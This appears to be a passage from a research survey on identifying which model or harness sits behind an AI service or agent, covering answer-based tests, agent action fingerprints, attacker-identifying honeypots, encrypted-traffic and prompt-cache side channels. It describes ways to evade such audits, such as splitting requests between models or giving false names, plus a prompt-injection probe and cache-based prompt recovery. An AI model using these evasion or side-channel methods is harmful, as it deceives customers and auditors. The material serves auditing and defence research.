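The study used 24 pairs of models, half for development and half held out. Each half contained six pairs from the same family and six from different families. Chen ran 30 texts through each pair in three separate rounds. In the development half, every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and every different-family pair at most 0.53. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 before collecting the held-out data.

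| | Development | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with usable data in all three rounds | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same-family pairs detected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Different-family pairs told apart | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Half of the held-out pairs dropped out because services rate-limited requests, omitted token counts or had no route that the account's data policy allowed. Including those pairs, the rule gave a correct verdict on four of 12. The sample is too small to estimate the detection rate precisely, with a 95% interval from 15% to 85%.

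One missed pair, dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, scored 0.43, although the undated versions had scored 0.79 in development. The other missed pair, two Qwen 3.8 models, scored 0.54. A threshold of 0.54 would have worked equally well in development and would have caught the Qwen pair. But the only reason to choose it comes from the held-out scores, and using those scores to set the threshold would turn the held-out pairs into development data.

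According to Chen, the score measures whether two models share the software that prepares their text, but models in the same family can use different software. The development pairs happened to include too few such cases. Adding more pairs of the same kind would have made the threshold look even more reliable without correcting the mistake.

This failure does not apply directly to the other methods, because token counts are a cruder signal than the content of answers. But it does make an accuracy figure hard to trust if the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the test results or left out cases they could not measure. Li and colleagues compared several thresholds for rejecting unknown models and used the same results to recommend two of them. LLMmap's main test used new system prompts but the same 42 models it was trained on.

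KBF does better here because its limit comes from the genuine model's own answers and the September repeat used the same procedure. Parikh also ran a blind test in which ten models on another hosting service answered under code names. The program recorded its guesses before the models' identities were revealed. All ten guesses were correct, but with so few models the 95% interval extends down to 69%.

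The first version of *FLIPS* reported near-perfect results because information from the test had leaked into the classifier, according to a later correction. The corrected accuracy is 77%, but Parikh's October 2026 paper still cites the old figure of 96%.

### Models missing from the list

Most of the headline figures come from closed-set tests, which include only models on a known list. A method built for such a test identifies an unlisted model as the most similar listed one, and high accuracy on listed models is little evidence of how often this happens. The table compares results for listed and unlisted targets, including results from *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), which trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 24 models. Its F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

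| Study | Target on the list | Target not on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 95.3% correct, 42 versions | About 82% correct on whether the target is listed |
| Richardeau and colleagues | 77% correct, 237 configurations | Flags 41% of unlisted targets; 23% of its flags are right |
| *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis* | Average F1 of 0.968, 24 models | Mistakes none of five for a listed model |
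| Li and colleagues | 80.6% correct, 27 models | Stricter thresholds reject more unlisted targets but also more listed ones |
| Parikh | 92.5% correct, 94 models | Not tested |

The five unlisted models in the API gateway study are the most encouraging result, but five are too few to rule out an error rate of 45%. *FLIPS* had a harder task because it tries to recognise a particular configuration, including the system prompt and sampling settings, and its 237 configurations come from only 25 models. For 91% of the unlisted samples, the nearest listed configuration differed in a single respect, such as the system prompt. Detection improved considerably when the unlisted configurations differed from every listed one in at least two respects. Mistaking an unlisted configuration for a similar listed one would often not matter to an observer who only wants to know the model.

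"Open-set" can also mean that users can add new models to a tool without retraining it, which is a weaker ability than recognising that a model is unknown. Pasquini and colleagues built a version of LLMmap that is open-set in this weaker sense. It identified 91% of targets that were in its training data and 81% of targets that were not, after the team had added a reference for each of the new models. Every target in both tests was therefore among the models LLMmap could choose from.

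Pasquini and colleagues regard a target without a reference as a special case that occurs only for a short period after a model's release. That seems too optimistic, because a company can fine-tune a model for its own agent and never offer it to anyone else. No outsider could then collect a labelled reference for that model.

### Families, versions and fine-tuned copies

A method can identify the right model family but the wrong version. In Parikh's test with 40 answers, 96.0% of guesses named the right family and 92.5% named the exact model, so nearly half of the errors stayed within the family. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested pairs of related models and found that some were easy to tell apart, while others could be distinguished only modestly better than by guessing. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) lists distinguishing models within a family as a remaining challenge.

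Researchers disagree about what the right answer is for a fine-tuned model. A developer looking for unlicensed copies wants it to match its source. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making small changes to each question and comparing how the two models' answers shift. Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B under six sampling settings each, and it traced them to their source in eight of the 12 cases.

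Someone concerned with safety may want to distinguish a modified model from its original. Richardeau and colleagues tested LLMmap on models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, and it generally identified them as the originals. The identification is correct about ancestry, but an observer who relied on it would expect refusals that no longer occur.

Similar answers do not prove ancestry either. The company Writer has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. Parikh found that Palmyra's answers and those of Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. This is consistent with one model being derived from the other, but two models trained on similar data could also answer alike.

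### From test models to deployed agents

The references can be wrong. Parikh collected them through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, and did not record which host answered. A later check estimated that about 17% of the reference for one Mistral model came from a host whose answers did not match that model. Replacing the affected references did not change the main conclusions of Parikh's audit, but the accuracy figures are still based on the original references, which include the mismatched answers.

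References also go out of date. Fang and colleagues retested their 16 models for several months. All were stable after seven weeks, but two had drifted by the ninth week. After about six months, 10 of the 11 retested models still matched their references, while GLM-5's disagreement with its own earlier answers had risen from 4% to 16.5%. An observer who did not know about such an update could mistake it for a substitution.

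Most of these tests also assume that one model gives all the answers and that nobody is trying to mislead the observer. But an operator may route requests between models, and a seller may imitate another model's fingerprint. Pasquini and colleagues tested a milder defence that altered replies containing a refusal or a model's name. It cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but they recovered most of the loss by switching to other kinds of question.

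Very few of the tests involve agents. Fang and colleagues ran KBF through three of them, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 as the model. OpenClaw's harness added about 30 kilobytes of text to the input. In all four combinations they tried, the answers stayed close enough to the model's reference to avoid a false alarm. They did not report putting a different model inside any of the agents, so the test doesn't show how often KBF would detect a substitution there. KBF also requires the agent to answer more than a hundred factual questions, and a shop's support agent might well refuse.

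## Controlled tests that identify a model from an agent's actions

A shop's support agent can refuse to answer factual questions, but it has to call tools to look into a missing parcel, and someone may be able to record those calls. In 2026 several teams tested whether an agent's actions identify its model. They used the same design as the tests of answers, except that the references described each known model's actions.

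### Where the habits come from

At each turn, the model usually has several reasonable next actions. Wang and colleagues, whose LIDAR method audits coding agents, gave three models the same small bug to fix in the same harness. DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again before finishing. MiniMax M3 also looked up where the code was used, ran the tests and explained its steps as it went. Someone who saw only the final code would miss these differences.

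Developers now train models specifically to use tools, and each developer uses its own data and methods. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that this training puts a model's tool preferences into its weights, so they persist when the text around a request changes. A model's response to an error is informative for a similar reason, since it can retry at once, look for the cause or change its request. *AgentTrace* (2026) represents a run as a list of tool-call arguments, each with its outcome and any error type, and infers the model from several such lists.

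*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) tested a classifier on coding agents' actions in tasks that were absent from its training data, to check whether it was only memorising which actions belong to which task. Accuracy fell by only 0.007, so the classifier was mostly recognising a style of working.

The harness also affects an agent's behavior. It determines which actions are available, whether the model sees a web page as an image or as text, and when a run stops. Some harnesses also retry failed calls, so a retry in a log may come from the harness rather than the model. The same study found five or more edits in a row in 43% of DeepSeek-V3's runs in a harness named Moatless, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

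Researchers try to hold either the model or the harness constant. *Whose Agent Are You?* compares harnesses by keeping the model fixed where possible. The model cannot be kept fixed for the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents, so the paper treats each as one combination of model and harness.

### Browser agents on a website that only watches

Lugoloobi and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 14 models 1,050 tasks each, either answering questions from Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. All the models used Midscene.js, a harness that shows the model only screenshots. The team reduced the page's log of each visit to 41 numbers, such as the average pause between events and the spread of the clicks across the screen. They then trained a classifier on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

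The study's headline result, a maximum F1 score of 0.96, is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the four sets of tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The lowest score for any model was 0.45.

The site also needs a fairly long visit to identify the model. The average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete visits. An agent that opens one page, reads a price and leaves would reveal little through this channel.

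Timing contributed most to the identifications, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied, so the classifier may have been partly recognising the computers that ran the models. To check this, the team ran three open models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, and about 0.70 to 0.73 without timing information. The check did not cover different hardware or locations, and the team reached five of the 14 models through outside services whose hardware it did not control.

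The classifier did more than sort models by ability. It identified Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 88% of one set of questions correctly, with an F1 score of 0.69. It identified UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating screens, with an F1 score of 0.90, although that model answered only 3% correctly.

The fingerprints depended heavily on the website and the task. A classifier trained on one set of tasks scored only 0.41 to 0.56 on the other set from the same site, and 0.26 to 0.30 on the other site. Training on both sets from a site restored the score to between 0.71 and 0.81. This matters less to site owners, who can collect data from visits to their own pages, than to someone who wants a fingerprint that works on every site.

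The classifier had much more trouble with models missing from its training data. The team removed one model at a time from that data and measured how well the classifier separated the removed model's visits from those of known models, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier knew it, scored below chance on three of the four sets, meaning the classifier tended to rate its visits as more like a known model's than the known models' own visits.

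The most serious limitation appeared when the team repeated the test with six of the models in a different harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. The table shows the range of F1 scores over two sets of tasks. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

| Harness in the training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
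| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

Training the classifier on visits from both harnesses restored most of its accuracy. But its training data then included every combination of model and harness in the test, so the result doesn't show that it could identify a model from its training data in a third harness.

### Random delays and fixed procedures

Because pauses between an agent's actions revealed so much, Lugoloobi and colleagues tested adding random delays as a defence. Longer delays reduced the original classifier's accuracy more. After the team retrained the classifier on visits with these delays, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the agent clicked, which kinds of keys it pressed and how often it followed links.

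Another defence prescribed a browsing procedure in the task instructions to make the models behave alike. With four models on a shopping task, this lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining the classifier on visits that followed the procedure raised the score to 0.96.

Adding delays slows down every task the defender's agent performs. Collecting the study's main data took about three days and $2,890 in model fees, and fitting a classifier takes about three seconds. An observer needs labelled visits from agents that use the same defence, so a private or frequently changed procedure could make it harder for the observer to keep up. The team did not test a harness that standardises clicks and timing directly, which would not depend on the model following instructions.

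### Coding agents with references for each harness

LIDAR deals with the harness problem by storing separate references for each harness. This suits an auditor who runs the harness and so knows which one it is.

The auditor gives the agent three small programming tasks designed to show whether it checks its own changes, how it responds to a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions. Each task has two versions, so a complete sample is six runs. LIDAR converts these runs into 272 measurements, including the order in which the agent reads, edits and tests. It ignores response times, so a slow server does not directly alter the fingerprint.

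Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They also ran LLMmap, the earlier method that identifies a model from its answers, through the same harnesses.

| Harness | LIDAR, all 24 models listed | LLMmap, all 24 models listed | LIDAR open-set test: listed models accepted and named correctly | LIDAR open-set test: unlisted models mistaken for listed ones |
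| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 44.6% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 56.7% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 56.1% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing of the three closed-set figures because the team developed LIDAR on the other two harnesses, then applied it to this one with newly collected references but no further tuning. The comparison with LLMmap is less reliable because the team had to adapt LLMmap to a setting it was not built for.

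The open-set test used references for 16 models. Four more models helped set the threshold for rejecting a match, and another four appeared only in the final test. The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reference models LIDAR named correctly and the share of models outside that set it rejected. For OpenCode, these shares were 75.8% and 85.0%, which average about 80%. The other two harnesses gave almost the same average. All four test models had close relatives among the references, which made the task harder, but four models are too few to show how LIDAR would perform on new releases in general.

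LIDAR drew on many behaviours to identify a model. When the team grouped measurements that described the same behaviour, the largest group typically supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence for a correct match, and it typically took 25 to 31 groups to supply 80%. In a smaller test with six models, a system prompt that told the model to hide its identity left accuracy at 100% in OpenCode and reduced it from 97% to 92% in mini-swe-agent.

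The team did not test a provider that imitates another model's patterns of action or sends only the audit tasks to the genuine model. It also did not test agents that switch between models, or harnesses for which it had no references.

### Choices that carry over between harnesses

A website or tool provider cannot choose the visiting agent's harness and may not know which one it is, so it needs a signal that the harness barely affects. CAPTA, developed by Yan and colleagues, uses the agent's preferences as that signal. Before returning the requested information, the service asks multiple-choice questions with several acceptable answers and records the agent's choices.

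In a published example, the researchers asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked red and GPT-5.6-Luna picked blue, each 20 times out of 20. CAPTA scores the answers much as Parikh's test does, but adds one to each count instead of 0.1.

With seven colours, the probability of "red" is (20 + 1)/(20 + 7), or 21/27, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1/27 for GPT-5.6-Luna, so a single answer of "red" favours DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 21 to 1. A second question that favoured the same model equally strongly would raise the odds to 441 to 1. However, Qwen-3.7-Flash also picked red every time, so other questions are needed to distinguish it from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

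Yan and colleagues tested 25 models from ten families without an agent around them. CAPTA identified the model correctly 91.7% of the time from five questions and 99.0% from ten. It needed 21 questions to reach 99% for every model, mainly because Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 have similar preferences. The test answers came from the same collection as the references, so these figures do not measure how well the references work after a model update.

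Asking the models their names worked badly, as it had in the earlier tests of answers. Each model answered ten times, and 20 of the 250 answers, or 8%, gave the exact model. Another 36% named a wrong model or a wrong company. Two models were right every time, but Claude Sonnet 5 was consistently wrong, calling itself GPT-5 in all ten answers.

The team then tried CAPTA on seven models in each of four agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), using the same references for all four. Average accuracy was 94.1% after one interaction with ten answers and 99.7% after three interactions. The classifier had only seven models to choose from, so these figures are not comparable with the 99.0% for 25 models.

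A change of harness could ruin the Oxford fingerprints but leave CAPTA's mostly intact. Suppose model A takes 3 seconds to choose a click and model B takes 5. One harness adds 1 second to every action and another adds 4. A classifier trained on the first harness learns to associate 4 seconds with A and 6 with B. In the second harness, A takes 7 seconds and B takes 9, so the classifier labels both of them B. The models still differ by 2 seconds, but both times are now outside the range the classifier learned.

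The Oxford classifier used many measurements besides time, but a harness can change those too. A model that reads the page's text may search, scroll and click differently from one that sees only an image of the page. CAPTA compares choices among the same options, worded the same way, whichever harness presents them. The harness affects those choices mainly through the other text it gives the model.

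That text can still matter. Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to identify in OpenClaw, at 67.1% after one interaction. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the warning changed the model's preferences. More answers raised the figure to 96.5%. Changing the task had little effect, since references collected without a particular task still gave about 99% accuracy when the agent was asking about weather or flights. Accuracy fell when the questions reached the models in a different format from the one used for the references. This explanation fits the results, but no study has tested it directly by running CAPTA and the Oxford method on the same agents.

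CAPTA can also reject models that are not on its list. With 20 listed and five unlisted models, 30 questions and one choice of threshold, it rejected 89.9% of attempts by unlisted models and correctly identified the model in 94.7% of attempts by listed ones. It needs the agent to cooperate. All four agents answered the questions when they used an add-on that mentioned a possible verification step, but when agents contacted a service directly, they sometimes needed the user's approval first.

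AgentProv also relies on a choice among fixed options, in this case tools. The auditor offers the suspect model several tools that could do the same job, such as calendar tools from different suppliers, and counts how often it picks each one. The auditor then repeats the test with a trusted copy of the advertised model. Suppose the trusted copy picks three tools 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, and the suspect picks them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The squared differences add up to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. To judge whether that total is large, AgentProv shuffles the answers between the two models 1,000 times and recalculates the total each time. It reports a mismatch if the real total exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

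Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared 36 open models in this way, using 20 such situations and 50 choices in each. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. An older test based on wording did equally well. The tests differed when the team added a system prompt to one of two copies of the same model, as a provider might do without telling customers. In 15 such comparisons, AgentProv raised one false alarm (7%), while two tests based on text raised ten (67%) and eight (53%). With so few comparisons, AgentProv's actual false-alarm rate in this setting could be as high as 32%. Still, the results support the idea that hidden instructions change a model's wording more than its choice of tool.

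In small tests, AgentProv was hard to evade by imitation. It still detected a cheaper model that was instructed to copy the expensive model's choices. Training the cheaper model on the expensive model's tool calls evaded detection, but only in situations that the training had covered. Splitting requests between the two models worked better. When the expensive model handled 40% to 50% of the requests, the test no longer reported a mismatch.

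AgentProv also requires more control than most outsiders have, because the auditor must choose which tools the model is offered. A developer with access to the model can do this, but a customer of the shop's support agent could only record the agent's choices among the tools the shop installed, which may include just one for refunds.

### Decoys that identify an attacking agent

When an agent attacks a network, defenders cannot question it or see its conversation, but they control the systems it is trying to enter. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built honeypots to identify the model and harness behind such an attack. The honeypots offer something an attacker wants and require ordinary-looking interactions to reach it. Some of these interactions prompt the agent to state its model, while others produce evidence of how the model writes or how the harness handles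 tools.

The team ran simulated attacks with 15 models, mostly in three harnesses. On two decoys that combined stated names with writing style, it identified the exact model in 90% to 92% of runs. Accuracy barely changed when the training data excluded the harness or attack type used in the test.

Most of that success came from agents that gave their real names. A rule that picks the first believable name was right in 84% to 90% of the runs, depending on the decoy. Guesses based on writing style alone were right in only 36% to 54%, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 models. Yan and colleagues found a much lower rate of real names, 8%. One possible reason is that they questioned models directly, while an agent may be able to find its model's name in its harness's settings.

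When the team told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The team could restore overall accuracy to 79% by ignoring any name for which it had no stored writing sample. This worked because the false names all belonged to models outside its collection, so it would not stop an attacker who claimed to be a model in the collection.

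In 30 runs with hidden instructions that explicitly asked for the agent's identity (a prompt injection), no agent gave its real name. Every agent recognised the trick, and some concluded that the whole system was a decoy. When the request was built into the normal procedure instead, the same five models gave their real names in 14 of 15 runs.

To identify the harness, the team used differences in how harnesses process tool results, limit slow commands and schedule several calls made at once. The software controls these behaviors, so they depend much less on the model's decisions. Using rules written before the test, the team identified the correct one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the correct answer rested on strict evidence, which never led to a wrong identification. Most of the other correct answers rested on weaker clues, which a model could sometimes reproduce by accident,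 for example by making its calls one at a time. One of the four harnesses, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test cannot fully separate the two.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues have also put a few decoys on the internet and recorded real attempted attacks. In one attack, the decoy identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, a combination that was not in the laboratory tests. Outside the laboratory, there is no known answer to check such identifications against, and the team describes these findings as sparse so far.

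## Measurements of timing and encrypted traffic

The size and timing of encrypted packets, and the speed of a provider's replies, can reveal what a user is discussing, which agent or model is answering, or how the provider's servers work. The best-known result concerns what users discuss, but only the other two kinds of information bear on an agent's architecture.

### Why encryption leaves a pattern

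Because encryption barely changes a message's length, a streamed reply can expose the length of each token. Suppose a service sends one token at a time and adds 150 bytes of fixed formatting to each. The tokens "Your", " parcel", " is" and " late" then produce messages of 154, 157, 153 and 155 bytes. An observer who knows the size of the formatting can subtract it to find that the tokens have 4, 7, 3 and 5 characters.

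In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used sequences of token lengths to reconstruct plausible replies, as *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random text to each streamed message.

The intervals between messages also reveal information. Some providers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, so predictable text arrives sooner. Carlini and Nasr showed in 2024 that a network observer could use these timing differences to infer properties of a conversation. In the same year, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used the total response time to estimate the number of tokens in a reply, which can reveal the target language of a translation.

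Tool calls add larger transfers and longer pauses, because the reply has to wait for the tool. When Zhang and colleagues recorded agents' traffic, running code on a remote machine produced a long exchange with many steps. A diagram tool produced some text, one call containing the whole layout, and then a long pause.

### What the user is discussing

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, trained classifiers to recognise a single topic, the legality of money laundering, from encrypted replies. For each of 28 commercial models, they collected up to 10,000 replies to 100 differently phrased questions on the topic, and replies to 11,716 unrelated questions. They kept a fifth of the phrasings for the final test.

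They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored 100.0% on Mistral Large, 98.6% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku and 71.2% on Amazon's Nova Lite. In the paper's text, 17 models score above 98%, but its results table shows 12.

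An observer monitoring a whole network would find the topic much more rarely than the classifiers did in this test. The researchers therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic:

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

For 17 of the 28 models, projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the observer would catch a fifth of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms. For eight of these models, precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

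These projections are fragile because they depend on a fairly small sample that produced no false alarms. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been used for testing, a single false alarm would have cut projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to 19%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise interpreting the projections conservatively.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. The researchers collected the results for the 28 models before any of these changes, so the scores don't describe the same services today.

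The observer in this study already knows which service the user is talking to, so the result reveals nothing about architecture. The recordings do show how many tokens the providers' servers send at a time. Most services sent one, Alibaba's Qwen models about four, Claude 3 Haiku six and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55.

### Which agent or model is in use

AgentPrint, a method Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, identifies agents from the traffic between them and their users. The team tested it on 50 popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions, files or tools. For each agent, they wrote 150 requests designed to make it use its special functions, and they excluded agents that had none. The method divides each traffic recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes travelling each way in each slice. A neural network then learns which patterns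 belong to which agent.

| Traffic the observer sees | F1 score, only the 50 agents | F1 score, other agents also present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |
| Only the exchange with ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |

The often-quoted 0.866 is the most favourable of four results. It includes traffic to other websites, such as when the browser loads outside material or the user follows a link in the reply. The open-set scores are only slightly lower, but that test used just 428 recordings of unlisted agents and 7,311 of listed ones. A snapshot from October 2024 contained 755,297 custom GPTs, so a real observer would encounter far more unlisted agents than the test included.

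All 50 agents ran on the same company's platform and shared the same web entry point. The classifier mostly recognised characteristic workflows, and it did best on agents with unusual tools. It often confused general-purpose agents that only wrote text. A correct match reveals the product's name, which the observer can use to find its public description, but it does not reveal the agent's instructions or tool schemas. The team used the matches mainly to infer facts about the user, such as their occupation.

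The largest benchmark for identifying models in 2026, by Pouryousef and colleagues, contains 60,000 exchanges. Its headline figure is a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, which is the share of each model's recordings that the classifier identified correctly, averaged across models. The detailed results give 95.7% for the full set of measurements, compared with 10% for random guessing.

These figures come from ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, all running on the researchers' own server. The tests included no commercial services, and every target was among the classifier's candidates. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with 20. Rewording the users' requests lowered accuracy more, from 93.2% to 69.5%.

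The most informative measurements described bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. These measurements alone gave 94.2% accuracy. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied within any one model, but took eight different values across the ten models. The team suggests that extra records sent by the serving software could explain this. If so, part of the fingerprint comes from something like a label of a particular length, which identifies a model without revealing anything about its design.

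The classifier's errors also suggest that it wasn't identifying models by their architecture. It almost perfectly separated two models built on the same Qwen3-14B architecture, one of which had further training in science. Most of its errors came from confusing a Phi model with a Llama model, although their architectures differ. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the deployed system. An observer can use it to recognise a system they have already recorded, but not to work out the size or structure of an unfamiliar one.

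The benchmark also covers teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, from fixing bugs to analysing contracts. Every agent used the same small Llama model, so differences in traffic came from the work rather than the model. The classifier identified the kind of task correctly about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% when the agents all talked to each other and 78.0% when a central planner coordinated them.

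A classifier trained on one of these arrangements and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time, compared with 83% when the arrangement stayed the same. How a team is organised therefore affects its traffic. This organisation is part of the architecture, but the researchers did not test whether an observer could infer it.

### How the provider's servers work

When a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token. Almost all chat models are decoder-only Transformers, in which each token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts share their first 5,000 tokens and differ in the last 250, the numbers for the first 5,000 are identical. A provider that has stored them from the first prompt needs to process only the last 250 tokens of the second, so the reply starts sooner.

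In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for this effect in September and October 2024. They compared waiting times for prompts whose beginnings should have been stored, or cached, with those for new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, one customer's request could speed up another's, which meant that customers shared a cache. At least five providers made changes after the team contacted them, such as ending this sharing.

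The audit also showed that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search, is decoder-only, assuming it is a Transformer. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture. The audit found faster replies even when only the beginnings of two texts matched. The returned lists differed, so the service was not simply repeating a stored answer and must have reused its computation for the shared beginning. It could not have done this with a model that lets every token depend on all the others, because a change at the end of the text would also alter the numbers for the beginning.

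This is the clearest case in these studies of timing revealing a model's architecture, but it answers only one yes-or-no question. For a chat model, the same test would confirm what almost everyone already assumes. The team found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily they could detect caching on one provider's service. But *CacheSolidarity* (2026) lists model size among the factors that affect the strength of the signal, along with the length of the shared text, server load and hardware. Because these other factors also affect the signal, it is hard to infer a model's size from a single waiting time.

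The output also gave hints about the servers. Embeddings from text-embedding-3-small changed very slightly when a reply came from the cache. Gu and colleagues suggest that the provider stores the intermediate numbers at lower precision to save space, but they could not confirm this.

Later audits found that cache sharing between accounts had returned through intermediaries. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025, both directly and through the gateway OpenRouter. All three kept accounts separate when customers connected directly. When OpenRouter sent requests under its own credentials, all three treated its customers as a single organisation and shared cached text between their accounts.

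Of these three findings, only the one about Fireworks came from timing. Its cached prompts took 0.39 seconds on average, and new ones took 0.43. For Groq and OpenAI, Fahey used the cached-token count that the interface returns with each reply, which is direct disclosure. The count showed reuse across accounts every time for Groq and in 4.8% of requests for OpenAI. Timing could also mislead, since cached prompts took longer on average than new ones in one direct test of Groq.

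*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) extended this work to more of OpenRouter's traffic, again relying mainly on reported counts. It found reuse across accounts for 12 of 28 model labels, which carried about a third of the token volume. It also examined five open-source gateways, none of which separated customers by default.

Agents suit this kind of test because their requests begin with long, fixed text. Sun and colleagues collected 17 publicly available request openings used by Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were long enough to be cached under common rules. Someone who has a copy of a confidential system prompt or tool schema could learn from a cache hit that a customer is using it. A hit could also show that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine. It would not reveal which customer it was, and the test works only while the text remains in the cache.

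Recovering unknown text is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried it in practice and failed, because one wrong token prevents a match and every guess is itself added to the cache. Sun and colleagues later succeeded in a narrow case, recovering eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted on one commercial route. Together the pieces held 16 bits of information, as much as one token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 65,536. A system prompt of several thousand tokens would hold far more, although ordinary prose is more predictable than random text.

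### What an observer needs

A traffic observer needs more than access to the right part of the network. AgentPrint also assumes that the observer can tell when a conversation with an agent begins and that the user talks to only one agent at a time. Pouryousef and colleagues hide all addresses from their observer but assume that each recording contains only one interaction. In practice, an observer would have to separate agent conversations from other traffic before using either classifier.

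Agents can be difficult to distinguish from ordinary programs even when a defender can see which program opened each connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested detection with this access, on an employee's own computer. Two rules based only on the structure of processes and connections flagged every ordinary program designed to behave like an agent. Telling these programs from agents required the identity of the remote service, but a provider may share its network addresses with unrelated services.

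The attacker also needs training data. During Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT allowed 40 requests to custom GPTs every three hours. At that rate, sending 150 requests to each of 50 agents from a single account would take more than 23 days. Anyone can collect recordings of a shop's public support agent, but an outsider may be unable to use a company's internal agent and so have no examples to learn from.

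McDonald and Bar Or recorded 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service and found that their classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do, but acknowledge that varied real traffic and network noise could reduce accuracy.

Updates can make an observer's classifier less accurate, because a new model, tool or way of grouping tokens can change the traffic. The protections that providers introduced in 2025 changed packet sizes directly. None of the three traffic studies reports how well a classifier trained before an update works afterwards. There is reason for caution because, as Pouryousef and colleagues note, laboratory results on identifying websites from encrypted traffic did not always carry over to real conditions.

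Observing a shared cache requires an account whose requests reach that cache, but not a position on the network. The observer must also already have the exact beginning of the prompt, which for a shop's private support agent is usually the text they are trying to find.

### Defences and their costs

McDonald and Bar Or evaluated three defences against topic recognition. They tested padding on live traffic and simulated the other two on recorded traffic. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect.

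| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. However, group size alone does not guarantee protection, since the Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time and still scored 99%.

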